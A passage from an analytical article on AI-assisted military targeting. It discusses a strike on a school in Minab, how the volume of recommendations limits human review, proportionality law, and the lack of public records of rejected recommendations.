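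The command had also lost people whose job was to raise such doubts. At the hearing in May, Cooper confirmed that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten staff to one, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Bloomberg's sources said civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the school site before the strike.

#### The record after the strike

The military evidently kept records, but few people can see them. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, establishing that an American strike had hit the school. The third stage, a review of all the relevant images and intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official told Cohen that an independent investigation was meant to replace it.

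That investigation included interviews with service members involved in the strike, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see the details. Cohen's sources said the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. Officers who cannot find out why a target was wrong also lack the kind of feedback that helped civilians in experiments judge an AI's reliability.

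### How pace and volume limit review

If a system makes 50 recommendations a day and a proper check takes 20 minutes, checking them all takes almost 17 hours of staff time. At 20 seconds each, the checks take less than 17 minutes in total.

If the team has only ten staff hours, it can properly check 30 recommendations and must leave 20 unchecked. With an error rate of one in ten, those 20 would contain two wrong targets on average. Better explanations would not help the team catch those two, because nobody would read them.

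Better explanations could shorten the checks. If a clear display of the source data cut each check to five minutes, the team could review all 50 recommendations in just over four hours. But commanders might use the saved time to ask for more targets. At 200 recommendations a day, five-minute checks would again take almost 17 hours.

The Washington Post reported that Central Command had hit 5,500 targets in the war against Iran by 11 March, or about 460 a day over 12 days. Checking each day's targets for 20 minutes apiece would take more than 150 hours, or about 19 eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could provide that many people, and staff had examined many of the targets before the war. But sites can change after an early review, as the one in Minab had, and three people familiar with American procedures told the newspaper that older targets may not have been vetted again.

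Reports of how many targets the AI produced differ too much to allow a better estimate. The Decoder reports roughly 1,000 on the first day. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett write in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that Central Command claimed to generate 1,000 per hour. At that rate, spending 20 minutes checking each target would require about 333 people working at once.

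### When every target is lawful

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that producing targets faster could increase destruction even if officers checked every recommendation and all of them were lawful. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on military targets but does not oblige an army to attack all of them. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and process more targets, a limit that AI weakens.

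The proportionality rule does little to limit the total number of civilian deaths, because commanders apply it to one attack at a time. Suppose each of 100 strikes is expected to kill one civilian, and each has a large enough military advantage to make that lawful. If an AI finds 5,000 more targets of the same kind, striking them could kill 5,000 more civilians without any strike being unlawful. Explanations might make it easier for commanders to approve all of these strikes by confirming that each target is genuine.

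Shereshevsky and Shany consider a stricter rule for strikes that rely on AI decision support. The rule could presume these strikes illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow them only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would have trouble agreeing on what "high-value" means, and that a defender might place more soldiers among civilians to exploit the rule.

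Shereshevsky stresses that the argument is theoretical. Armies have destroyed cities without AI, and it is unclear whether a state determined to attack widely would do much less damage without it. A longer target list could reduce harm in some cases, because the law requires commanders choosing between targets that offer a similar military advantage to attack the one that endangers civilians less. But that duty applies only when they have to choose, so if they have enough missiles for both targets, the longer list means more strikes.

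Dorsey and Moffett add that precision is a poor measure of success in such a campaign, because a strike that hits its intended target can be technically precise. The missiles that hit the school in Minab may have landed exactly where officers aimed them.

### What remains hidden

Journalists can establish that a strike went wrong, and sometimes why. They rarely learn about the wrong recommendations that officers rejected, because those leave no damage to investigate, so nobody outside the armed forces can calculate what share of errors the officers caught. Anonymous sources may also have reasons to blame the software or the analysts, and outsiders cannot check their accounts against the system's logs.

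Official statements mostly describe who had the authority to decide. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision in Minab. That is very likely true, but it does not show whether that person saw how old the data was or had time to look at a recent image. The armed forces could answer such questions by recording what appeared on the screen for each recommendation, which sources the officer opened, how long the review took and whether the target later proved wrong.

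No public case from a military cyber operation can be assessed in this way. Governments disclose some cyber attacks, but not what an AI recommended to the operators, what evidence they saw or which recommendations they rejected. Outsiders are also less likely to discover a mistake. In Minab, journalists could work from satellite images, videos and missile fragments. If an AI linked the wrong server to a military unit and the resulting attack shut down a clinic's records, the clinic's staff might mistake the attack for an ordinary computer failure.
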